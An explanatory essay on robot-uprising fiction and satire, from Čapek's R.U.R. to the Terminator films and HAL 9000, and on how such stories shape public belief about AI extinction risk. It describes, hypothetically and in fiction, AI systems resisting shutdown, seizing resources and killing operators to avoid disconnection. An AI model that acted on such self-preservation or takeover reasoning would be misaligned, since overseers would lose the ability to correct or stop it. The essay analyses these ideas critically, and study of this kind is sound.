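# Robot-uprising fiction and satire, and public fear of extinction by AI

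## The extinction argument and how a story can change a belief

Robot-uprising fiction includes plays, films, comedy sketches and mock news in which machines built to serve people turn on their makers, usually in open revolt or war. The plot is about a century old. Some AI researchers argue separately that there is an extinction risk from AI, meaning that advanced AI systems could cause the death of all humans. Most people encountered the fiction before they heard this argument.

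Someone who hears a researcher on the news warn that AI could kill everyone might think of Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The films may have made the warning seem likelier than it is, or sillier. They may also have left the viewer's estimate of the risk unchanged but led the viewer to imagine a different scenario from the one the researcher had in mind.

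### The argument and its critics

The extinction argument goes roughly like this. Developers build a system that is better than people at planning and at getting things done in the world. The system pursues a goal other than the one they intended, which researchers call misalignment. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system gathers resources and resists shutdown. People need the same resources and can switch the system off, so they are an obstacle to its goal.

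This argument does not require the system to hate anyone. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project whose engineers flood an anthill without any grudge against ants. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a London think tank's report for policy makers, lists this kind of harm without malice among its main conclusions and finds that nearly all careful accounts of the risk reject the robot uprising outright. Eden was more guarded about whether machines would try to preserve themselves. He wrote that some theorists had argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive, but that at least one version of the argument rests on several assumptions.

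Critics call the whole chain speculative. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects their objections to rebut them, so it is a more reliable guide to what sceptics argue than to how strong their arguments are. One objection is that the disaster requires a long series of conditions and would not happen if any of them failed. Another is that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, and that developers will learn from the small failures. Some sceptics doubt that intelligence is a single quality that a machine could have in large amounts; they think it may be a collection of separate methods, each good for one task. The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in 2015 that designing safety measures for such systems was like trying to design airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Several of these objections date from the 2010s, and those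 about timing depend heavily on how remote the technology looked then. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that waiting for visible danger is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning, since safety work may itself take a long time.

Many critics also see the danger instead in what companies, armies and governments do with existing systems. Unfair automated decisions are a standard example. Some of these critics add that talk of extinction distracts from such harms.

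The two camps will fault the same film for different things. Someone who accepts the extinction argument will object that the machine hates people and that the humans have a chance of winning, because an audience that expects a war won't recognise a quick catastrophe caused by an indifferent machine. Someone who thinks the danger lies with people will object to making the machine the villain, since that shifts blame away from the general who deployed it and the firm that sold it. Critics who say Hollywood obscures the real risk therefore need to specify which risk they mean.

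Readers can compare a story with either view by asking what the machine wants, what body it has, how fast it acts, whether people can fight back, and which humans are responsible. In the extinction argument, the machine wants something that has little to do with people, and it may have no body. People probably cannot fight back once it is far ahead of them, and the responsible humans are the developers who built something they could not control. Speed is less settled, and Eden found accounts of the arrival of superintelligence that ranged from a few hours to several decades. The critics would focus mostly on who is responsible. The same five questions apply to a stage play, a comedy sketch or a false news report, though a work may leave some of them unanswered.

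### Four ways a story can work on a belief

Psychologists and media researchers have named several ways a story can change a belief. These work over very different lengths of time, so a study well suited to detecting one can easily miss another.

Availability means judging an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated this with an emotionally neutral task. Students had 60 seconds to list seven-letter words of a set form. They produced an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter "ing" word has an "n" in that position. Estimates followed the same pattern. When asked how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, one group gave a median of 13.4 for the "ing" words and another gave 4.7 for the "n" words. Killer robots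 are like the "ing" words in that almost anyone can recall a scene with one, while hardly anyone can recall a scene of a machine that kills people as a side effect of some other project.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. An absorbed viewer has little attention left for arguing with the plot, and tends to find its claims more persuasive afterwards. Researchers can test for this by surveying viewers right after a film. If the humans win in the end, viewers may come away believing that humans would win, rather than believing the film's more frightening claims.

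Cultivation, a term from research on television, is a slower process in which long exposure to the same kind of media shapes people's beliefs. On this account, a single film has little effect, but decades of films in which clever machines turn violent can change what people believe. Cultivation is the hardest of the four to test because researchers can't assign people to thirty years of viewing.

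Researchers prime people by reminding them of an idea just before asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. A pollster who mentions *The Terminator* before asking about AI also primes respondents, even if she doesn't mean to. If their answers shift, she has learned what a reminder does in the next minute or so, but not what those people believe on an ordinary day.

### Why a detailed plot feels likely

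A story also supplies detail, which has an odd effect on judgements of probability. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest judged how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year.

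The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every course of events that includes both includes the suspension. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Yet the forecasters who saw only the suspension gave it a probability of 0.14%, while those who saw it together with the invasion gave the pair 0.47%, more than three times as much. (Both figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.) A sample of 245 students made the same error about a natural disaster. They gave a probability of 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes a flood and drowns more than 1,000 people, but 2.2% to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America, from any cause.

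Tversky and Kahneman thought that people tend to answer an easier question, which is how likely the break in relations would be *given* an invasion. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together. Motives have a similar effect. In another of their problems, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher. A screenwriter who gives a computer a reason to kill adds the same kind of detail.

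The forecaster test is imperfect evidence of muddled thinking because each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion may also have reminded some of a route to a diplomatic break that they would otherwise have missed. If so, the group asked only about the break guessed too low because they hadn't thought of that route. Even then, the two averages cannot both be right. Tversky and Kahneman also said they had designed their problems to draw out such errors, so the results don't show how common the errors are in ordinary life, and none of the experiments involved watching a film.

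An invented film plot might have five steps: an army gives a computer control of its weapons, the computer comes to treat its operators as a threat, it fires on cities, the factories it controls build robot soldiers, and the survivors organise a resistance. If each step has a 50% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of the whole plot is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The bare claim that an AI system will one day attack people on a large scale must be at least as likely, because it covers this plot and every other way such an attack could happen. If the Istanbul forecasters are any guide, many people will feel that the detailed plot is more likely than the bare claim.

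The 3% figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the previous step has happened, the probability of the whole plot is about 33%. Whether or not the steps are independent, the plot cannot be more likely than its least likely step, but people often break even that rule. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the probability of three independent events all happening, and fewer than half of his respondents consistently rated the combination no more likely than its least likely event. Prompting people to count seems to help. In a question about heart attacks among men over 55, Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate from 65% to 25% by asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage", and to 11% by also having people first estimate how many of the men were over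 55.

The same multiplication applies to the extinction argument, and sceptics more or less make this point when they complain about its series of ifs. Four steps at 50% each, a figure used only for illustration, would give about 6%. A defender can reply that the steps are broad. The argument doesn't specify the system's goal or how the system achieves it, so each step covers many possibilities, whereas a screenplay has to choose one. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people who judge by scenarios consider an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. An AI catastrophe with no particular plot is the second kind of outcome, so someone who reasons from films could overrate the risk of a robot war while underrating the general risk.

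### Fictional evidence and fictional insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, discussed the Skynet reaction in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He did not think these people believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story. But he argued that the film was "cognitively available", and that people treated it like a historical case, as though its events had happened on another planet much like Earth.

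Yudkowsky had two complaints about this. First, a novelist must choose one possible future and fill in its details, down to the colour of a character's earrings, and can never write "I don't know" where a forecaster would have to. Second, novelists and screenwriters must choose a future that is entertaining. Yudkowsky cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Bostrom thought this might be far more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

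Yudkowsky measured the problem in bits, where one bit halves the range of possibilities. The five-step plot above is a five-bit claim. He put the scenario of *The Matrix* at roughly a hundred bits, and said that someone who starts by asking whether it will come true has skipped nearly all of the work, which is finding reasons to single out that possibility. The film also leads people to ask who will win, rather than what other kinds of mind someone might build or whether there would be a fight at all.

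The essay offers little evidence about audiences. It rests on Yudkowsky's own conversations, and he cites no study for his claim that a glimpse of a single word can strongly sway probability estimates. Its account of the error is more persuasive and fits the Skynet viewer well. That viewer is now estimating a different danger, though the estimate itself may not have changed at all.

The best-known reply is *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), in which the computer engineer Wei Dai agreed that fiction gives little evidence but argued that it can give insight, chiefly by introducing readers to a hypothesis they had never considered and ought to take seriously. This is useful to people because, unlike a reasoner with unlimited computing power, they have not already thought of every hypothesis. One reader commented that the shape-shifting assassin of *Terminator 2* had given him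 an early notion of an agent that simply pursues its goal efficiently. Another objected that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis of what could happen, and that a storyteller asks only what would make a good story.

The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Tversky and Kahneman had already accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned that relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities can be badly misleading. A film can make a viewer consider a possibility, but the viewer has to judge its likelihood on other grounds.

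### Viewing and fear

A survey taken at one moment is the easiest way to collect evidence on whether films have changed what people believe about AI, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose it finds that people who have seen many robot-uprising films are more afraid of AI than people who have seen few. The films may have frightened them. But people who already worried about machines may have sought out the films, or an interest in technology may have led the same people to both the films and the news about AI. Worried respondents may also remember more of the films they have seen. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single survey, and adjusting for age or education only accounts for the causes they thought to measure.

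An experiment gives better evidence of the film's effect. If researchers randomly assign people to watch the film or something else, the two groups should differ beforehand only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference in fear to the film if it is too large to be chance. But the experiment measures the effect of one more film on people who already know the plot, because it would be very hard to recruit a control group that has never heard of a robot uprising.

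## R.U.R.: the first robot revolt

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in November 1920. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, the firm that makes and sells the robots. Nobody had heard of a robot uprising before the play, because "robot" did not yet mean an artificial worker. An amateur company performed it on 2 January 1921, and the National Theatre in Prague followed later that month. By 1923 it had been translated into about thirty languages.

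The word *robot* is closely related to *robota*, Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished it after the revolutions of 1848. Karel Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter. Karel had thought of calling his workers *Labori*, and Josef, with a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them robots. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, notes that this anecdote doesn't show Josef had *robota* in mind. But Karel was certainly thinking about machines and unfree labour. In May 1920, summarising a book about work, he had described machines as iron slaves that made human slaves unnecessary.

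The factory in Čapek's play kneads its robots from an artificial living substance, not iron, and spins their nerves in a mill. They look so human that a visitor mistakes the manager's typist, a robot, for a human girl. In 1936 Čapek was still protesting that he had never meant "plate metal dummies stuffed with cogwheels".

Dangerous creations were already familiar in fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist abandons the creature he has made, then destroys the mate he is making for it because he fears the pair would breed and threaten humanity. The people of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) have destroyed their newer machines because a writer persuaded them that machines were evolving and would become their masters.

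### Cheap labour and its buyers

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, a robot costs 150 dollars fully dressed, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It works for three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included, and replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the business manager, says that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go out of business. Harry Domin, the general manager, accepts that every worker in the world will lose his job. He expects goods to be practically free within ten years, leaving people with nothing to do but perfect themselves. Helena Glory visits him on behalf of a league that wants to liberate the robots, and agrees to marry him that same day.

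Ten years later, American workers have risen up and smashed robots, and people have given the robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments have since turned robots into soldiers and fought many wars. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Helena assumes that their commander ordered it. The paper also reports a week without a single human birth. Universities petition for limits on robot production because they expect mankind to die out, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. Dr Gall, the firm's physiologist, says that nobody dares to demand a complete stop because the public finds robots too convenient and would stone anyone who did.

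Robots are supposed to want nothing, but now and then one throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. The firm's strict rule is to send any robot that does this to the stamping mill. Gall has been working on pain nerves, because robots that feel no pain damage themselves. Helena is horrified by how strange the robots are and asks him to give them souls. She thinks that if they were a little more like people, they would understand people and couldn't hate them. Gall secretly alters a few hundred, mainly by making them more irritable. Helena has placed one of these, Radius, in the library so that he can read everything. He smashes some statues, tells her that he wants to be master over people, and escapes the mill because she pleads for him.

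The robots revolt soon afterwards. They seize firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The besieged managers vote to trade old Rossum's manuscript for their lives, since robots wear out in about twenty years and only the manuscript explains how to make more. Then they learn that Helena burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory because children had stopped being born. Busman takes half a billion in cash out to the robots and dies on the managers' own electric fence. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the firm's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

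A year later, robot expeditions have searched the world and found no living human besides Alquist. The robots have dug a billion tons of coal and filled every space with goods that nobody needs. Eight million of them have died, and the robots cannot make more. At the end, two young robots fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

### Who destroyed humanity

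The managers spend part of their last afternoon arguing about who caused the revolt. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, blames only the robots. Alquist blames himself and his colleagues, who acted "for profit, for progress". Gall confesses to secretly altering some robots, and Helena says he did it at her request. Busman calculates that Gall altered only about one robot in a million and concludes that the changes made no difference. He thinks humanity was doomed by the sheer number of robots, which the customers determined. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the robots Gall altered, which counts against Busman's view. But Radius would have been harmless without millions of armed followers whom other people had ordered and paid for.

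So the play covers human responsibility more fully than any of the other comparison questions. Critics who see the danger in firms and armies will find much of their case already there. Obedient robots also do much of the damage. They take the jobs and, as far as Helena can tell, kill the 700,000 civilians under orders.

The robots' motive doesn't fit the extinction argument, because they kill out of hatred and the argument is about indifferent harm. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Radius tells him that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and adds, "Read history." Helena's part in the story is closer to misalignment, since she and Gall change the robots to prevent hatred but produce it instead. The heaps of unwanted goods also somewhat resemble the output of a machine that continues its task after the people it served are gone.

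These robots have bodies, and they win by numbers and guns rather than by superior planning. People become dependent on them over many years, but the revolt reaches the island about a week after the first news of it, and the killing is complete within a year. Resistance fails because people have already handed over the work and the weapons. Nick Bostrom has complained that films never show humankind going extinct with nothing to replace it. Čapek's play comes close, since it kills everyone but one old man, but it does supply a replacement.

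Humans in the play face extinction from childlessness as well as from the robot revolt. Jordan observes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that they were doomed before Radius led the revolt, because they had stopped having children. Čapek never gives a biological cause, and Gall can only suggest that people have become superfluous, so the falling birth rate works better as an image of dependence than as a forecast.

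### What the first audiences feared

Opinion polling barely existed in the early 1920s, so the evidence about these audiences comes from critics, later scholars and Čapek himself, who disagree about what the robots stand for.

On 21 June 1923 a full house at the St Martin's Theatre in London heard the writers G. K. Chesterton and Bernard Shaw and the politician Commander Kenworthy debate the play's meaning. According to The Spectator (1923), Chesterton thought it was about industry and capitalism. He described a system whose directors might have a super-robot produce exactly what it liked while everyone else starved, until the people rose up and removed it. Kenworthy found lessons about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. There is some support for his reading in the play, where Domin responds to the first news of the revolt by planning a factory in every country, to make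 robots of different colours and languages and stir up hatred between them so that they can never unite.

Čapek replied in the *Saturday Review* that the critics had paid too much attention to the machines. Seton Hill University's web page *RUR* quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Jordan quotes his account of the two inventors. Old Rossum was a nineteenth-century materialist who wanted to make a man to prove God unnecessary, while young Rossum, the modern scientist, only wanted to manufacture. Čapek wrote that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", and he called this the comedy of science.

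Jordan connects the play with the efficiency movement in industry just before the First World War, which measured workers by output and ignored much else about them. By that measure, a robot that does the work of two and a half workmen is better than a human worker. He also mentions Čapek's horror at the war's mechanical and chemical weapons. Klíma treats the war as the great shock of Čapek's life in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, although illness had kept Čapek out of the army. Many of his literary friends then took up slogans from revolutionary Russia, but Čapek could not believe that more violence would solve anything.

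The manifesto's address to the robots of the world echoes the communist call to the workers of the world, which makes the fear of revolution hard to miss. In the English text, it comes from the "first International organization" of robots, though Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, translates the Czech as "first racial organization". Scholars disagree about who the revolutionary is. Kinyon compares Radius with Čapek's portraits of communist leaders. She also applies Hegel's idea that a master needs a living slave to recognise him as master. On this reading, Radius defeats himself by killing the people he wanted to rule. For Klíma, the revolutionary is Domin, who wants to remake the world all at once, in contrast to Alquist, who would rather lay one brick. Klíma was writing in Czechoslovakia after decades of upheaval, and he acknowledges that this history had put him on Čapek's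 side.

Domin complicates a purely anti-capitalist reading. When Alquist says that the dividends the shareholders dream of are the ruin of mankind, Domin replies that he would not have worked an hour for dividends and that he wanted to free people from degrading labour. The text supports both men. Bolton thinks Čapek's method was to let each character explain events without favouring any of them. That makes it risky to claim that the play has one message about machines, or that its audiences took one away.

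### The plot that survived

Later uprising stories, including the standard one, Skynet's war, mostly kept the revolt and dropped the economy around it. Some kept part of that economy, such as the film *Blade Runner*, in which a corporation makes artificial people for forced labour. But the shareholders, the customers who cannot do without their robots and the empty maternity wards largely disappeared.

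Selver and Playfair's English translation cut a robot leader called Damon and much of Alquist's last speech, but it kept the prices, the dividends and the governments clamouring for soldiers, so it isn't to blame for the neglect of the play's economics. The summary printed at the front of the acting edition already resembles the plot of a modern robot film. It attributes the revolt to Gall's changes, the use of robots as soldiers and their greater numbers, calls the rest "magnificent melodrama", and mentions neither the shareholders nor the births. The siege is easier to summarise than the economics and probably easier to sell, but someone who knows only the siege will look for danger in a machine that disobeys.

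### Asimov's reply

The American writer Isaac Asimov thought *R.U.R.* a terribly bad play made immortal by the word "robot". He was also tired of magazine stories in which a robot destroys its maker, and he called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that a robot is an engineered product and that engineers put safeguards on dangerous products, such as the hilt on a knife.

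The safeguards in Asimov's stories are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the manufacturer builds into every robot's brain. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov then wrote story after story about how the laws go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), Powell and Donovan, two men on Mercury, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, but gives the order casually and doesn't mention that their lives depend on it. Speedy was expensive, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law in him, and the area around the pool is dangerous to robots. As he approaches, the drive to protect himself grows until it balances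 the weak order, so he circles the pool at that distance, babbling as if drunk. The men use chemicals to increase the danger and push him back towards them, but he settles at a new point of balance. Powell then walks out into the deadly heat, and because the First Law overrides everything else, Speedy runs to save him.

Speedy doesn't rebel, and he follows all three laws. The trouble comes from how other people weighted those laws, since neither his makers nor Donovan had foreseen a dangerous pool combined with a half-hearted order. The drama comes from a badly specified instruction, which is much closer to misalignment than Radius's speeches are. Speedy's extra caution also had a commercial motive, as Gall's pain nerves did.

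The Three Laws are a weaker answer to Čapek's point about customers. A robot that cannot injure people is useless to a government that wants soldiers, and governments are among the Rossum firm's most eager buyers. The firm also had its own safeguard, the stamping mill, which Helena overrode out of pity. Asimov came closer to this problem in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Robots at a government research base keep dragging scientists away from brief, harmless doses of radiation, so the government has the manufacturer supply some robots whose First Law no longer forbids standing by while a person comes to harm. An angry technician tells one of these robots to get lost. It obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it, and when a psychologist identifies it, it attacks her.

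## The Terminator: what the film shows and what its audience believes

James Cameron directed *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the first film, a robot in human skin travels back from 2029 to Los Angeles to kill a waitress, Sarah Connor, before she can have the son who will lead the human resistance. A soldier, Kyle Reese, follows to protect her. In the second, a more advanced robot hunts her son John, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed older model to guard him. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays both the first film's killer and the second film's bodyguard. Skynet, the computer behind the war, never appears on screen, and viewers learn about its origins mainly from two short speeches.

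### Skynet's war

In the first speech, Reese tells Sarah that the military connected a new defence computer to everything and trusted it to run everything. The computer became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, machines rounded up survivors and took them to camps. Reese loaded bodies at one of these camps and has a bar code on his arm from it.

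The bodyguard in the 1991 film gives a more detailed account. A company called Cyberdyne Systems supplies the armed forces with computers. Bombers that carry these computers fly without crews and perform perfectly, so the government pays for Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over decisions about strategic defence. It learns very quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die, and the survivors fight machines until 2029. By then John Connor's soldiers have broken Skynet's defences, so it sends the assassins back in time.

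| Question | Skynet | The extinction argument |
|---|---|---|
| What does the machine want? | To survive, and to exterminate the people who threaten it | Something that has little to do with people, who are in its way |
| What body does it have? | At first only computers and missiles, later an army of aircraft, tanks and metal skeletons | Possibly none |
| How fast does it act? | Nuclear war on the day it becomes self-aware, then about 32 years of fighting | Disputed, with estimates from hours to decades |
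| Can people fight back? | Yes, and by 2029 they are winning | Probably not, once the system is far ahead of them |
| Which humans are responsible? | The military and its contractor | Developers who built something they could not control |

People lose control in the 1991 film in a way that is fairly close to the argument for AI extinction risk. They give Skynet more control each time it does well with what it already has, and its operators notice the problem only after it has the weapons. Skynet's first move also fits a machine that plans better than people do. It has no robots yet, so it attacks Russia to provoke a counterattack that destroys its operators.

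Skynet also resists shutdown, but it does so after becoming self-aware, whereas the system in the extinction argument resists for the sake of its goal and doesn't need to be conscious. A viewer who takes Skynet's self-awareness literally will think a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious, and may worry less about one that shows no sign of consciousness. The shutdown attempt was added to the story later. In the 1984 film, Reese doesn't mention one, and the computer simply decides that people are a threat.

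Both speeches describe a machine that fears what people will do to it, which doesn't quite support the view that Skynet hates humanity, as people often say. That idea comes from what Skynet does later, since it is still running extermination camps long after anyone could have shut it down. Nor is Skynet indifferent to the people it harms, because killing people is the only thing it ever seems to do.

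Skynet's later planning is poor for a superior intelligence. It spends three decades losing to guerrillas, and it builds soldiers that walk on two legs and carry rifles. The plot explains the human shape, because the assassins must pass for people, but film-makers often gave robots that shape anyway. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a study of the 134 science-fiction films with the highest ratings on IMDb, in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanlike shape.

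The war also falls far short of extinction. It kills three billion people, about half the world's population in 1997, and the survivors have a resistance movement and a leader. The 1991 film is more hopeful still, because it suggests that a few people can prevent the war by blowing up one laboratory.

That laboratory belongs to Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer whose work will lead to Skynet. When he learns this, he protests that nobody could have known, then helps to destroy his research and dies doing it. Critics who blame firms and armies could welcome this part of the story. But Dyson has been copying a chip from the wreck of the first Terminator, which came from the future that his copy will bring about. Strictly speaking, nobody in the story invented the technology, which makes everyone a little less responsible for it.

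Most of the parts that match the argument are in the dialogue. The images show metal skeletons marching over human skulls, and Schwarzenegger with half his face gone. If availability works as Tversky and Kahneman described, people probably recall these images, rather than the funding bill, when they hear about dangerous AI.

### HAL 9000

An older film, Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes closer to the extinction argument, though far fewer people die in it. A computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail. Bowman and Poole can't find a fault, so they shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting him, but HAL reads their lips. He kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off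 life support to the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's higher functions one by one.

A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman learns that the mission had a secret purpose that only HAL knew during the flight. The film doesn't explain the killings further, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explained them in his novel of the same name. HAL's makers had built him to report information truthfully, but officials had ordered him to hide the voyage's purpose from the crew. This conflict caused him to make errors, and he killed because he faced disconnection. Someone who has seen only the film could reasonably conclude that HAL made an ordinary mistake and then tried to save himself.

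On Clarke's account, HAL is a fairly good example of misalignment. He is polite throughout and has no quarrel with the astronauts, who have become an obstacle to the mission. Like Speedy in Asimov's "Runaround", he goes wrong because nobody had checked two of his instructions against each other. The officials who gave HAL those instructions are responsible. HAL has no body apart from the ship and its pods. Like Skynet in the 1991 film, he turns on people when they plan to switch him off. The main difference from the extinction argument is that HAL is not far beyond human abilities, so one determined man can still stop him.

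### Pulp singularities and newspaper pictures

Eden also thought *2001* was subtler than the usual film about AI. He wrote about the "singularity", a supposed turning point when intelligence far above the human level appears and nobody can foresee what comes next. He called film versions *pulp singularities*, such as Skynet's war and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. He complained that "singularity" had come to mean an army of hostile robots. Critics could then refute the films and think they had refuted the researchers, and some even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully rejected them.

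According to Eden, people overlook the idea of indifferent harm. He gave the example of the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without meaning to. He also quoted Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories because its top goal is to make paperclips. If people must have a fantasy to think with, Eden preferred *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless pupil sets off a force he can't stop.

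Eden had watched this confusion derail debates, and his account is believable, but he didn't measure what audiences think. He also acknowledged that some science fiction had greatly improved people's understanding of AI risk, and that scientists who warn about AI, including Stephen Hawking, had used films to explain what they meant. It is hard to say whether the films gained or lost listeners for the researchers' argument overall.

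Eden also blamed the press for illustrating articles about AI with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, a complaint other researchers have made for years. In 2022, a Google employee claimed that the company's conversation program LaMDA was sentient. Although LaMDA produced text and had no body, media outlets illustrated the story with pictures of a robot uprising, most commonly of the Terminator, according to LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022). In *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), University of Helsinki researcher Roos remarks that the Terminator still keeps him busy. The article traces such images to the science fiction of the 1960s, although Čapek's robots were on stage forty years earlier.

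Editors don't always have much choice of pictures for articles about AI. An Oxford researcher interviewed for Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* compared a picture of a robot above an article on language models to a pear above an article on apples, but accepted that stock libraries offer little else. Generating pictures with AI might not have helped. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a test in which more than 90% of the pictures of AI made by Stable Diffusion, an early text-to-image program, contained humanlike figures.

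People on both sides of the argument about AI object to these pictures. Eden thought they made a serious danger look silly. The non-profit Better Images of AI (2023) objects that pictures of sentient robots hide the accountability of the people who develop the technology. In a guide to choosing pictures, the group adds that misleading images create fear of technologies that don't exist and leave people uninformed about real threats (Better Images of AI, 2023). Both complaints could be right about different readers, but counting the pictures can't show which effect is more common.

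When another sequel, *Terminator: Dark Fate*, came out in 2019, BBC News reported in *Why Terminator* that researchers at the University of Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared the film could mislead the public about the actual dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said he disliked the films partly because they did not fit how people build AI systems. But in 2023 he signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

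### What Americans said in 2020

Two surveys asked the public more directly, but both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people had talked to a capable AI system by then, and the public's answers could be quite different now.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020, with quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. Respondents ticked the images they associated with AI. Helpful robots were the most common choice (647 people, 53%), followed by killer robots (527, 43%). It isn't entirely clear what the second figure means, because the paper's text describes a question about AI *in entertainment*, while the chart's heading describes one about the images that come to mind when people think of AI. Someone could easily associate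 killer robots with films and not with real machines.

Far fewer people believed in a takeover. Asked to tick the things AI can do, 624 respondents chose replacing human jobs and 532 chose running surveillance on people, but only 228, about 19% of the sample, chose taking over the world. Nearly half (48.8%) were optimistic about the future of AI, and about a fifth were pessimistic.

The survey also asked how realistic the AI was in particular films, series and games. For the *Terminator* films, 35.1% said realistic, 48.5% said unrealistic, and the rest weren't sure. For *2001*, 43.8% said realistic and 34.7% unrealistic, so Eden's preference for HAL had some public support. The series *Black Mirror* had the highest share of realistic ratings, at 56.9%. Only 34.7% said the *Terminator* films portrayed AI negatively, though this was the highest share for any title on the list. Another 39.8%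 saw a mix of positive and negative, perhaps because the most famous robot in the 1991 film protects the boy.

Before the survey, the researchers ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, and showed them clips from *Terminator 2* with a description of Skynet. Only one participant thought a doomsday like the one in the films was realistic, and that person immediately added that a more likely disaster was an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" that destroyed the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Another participant said that AI would not cause a doomsday, but that someone might use it to cause one. These are rough versions of the extinction argument and its critics' reply. Two people at a university are very weak evidence about the public, but their answers show that people who have just watched the film can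 still think of other scenarios.

### A p-value that does not fit its table

Nader and colleagues then looked for a link between entertainment and belief, first by comparing people according to where they got their information about AI. Entertainment was named by 560 respondents and the news by 572. Those who named entertainment were not significantly more likely to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could take jobs and run surveillance, but so were those who named the news. This may be partly because people who tick many boxes on one question tend to do the same on the next.

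This is weak evidence that films have no effect. Few people would describe *The Terminator* as a source of information, and respondents weren't asked what they had watched. At most, it shows that people who consciously learn about AI from entertainment are about as likely as other people to expect a takeover.

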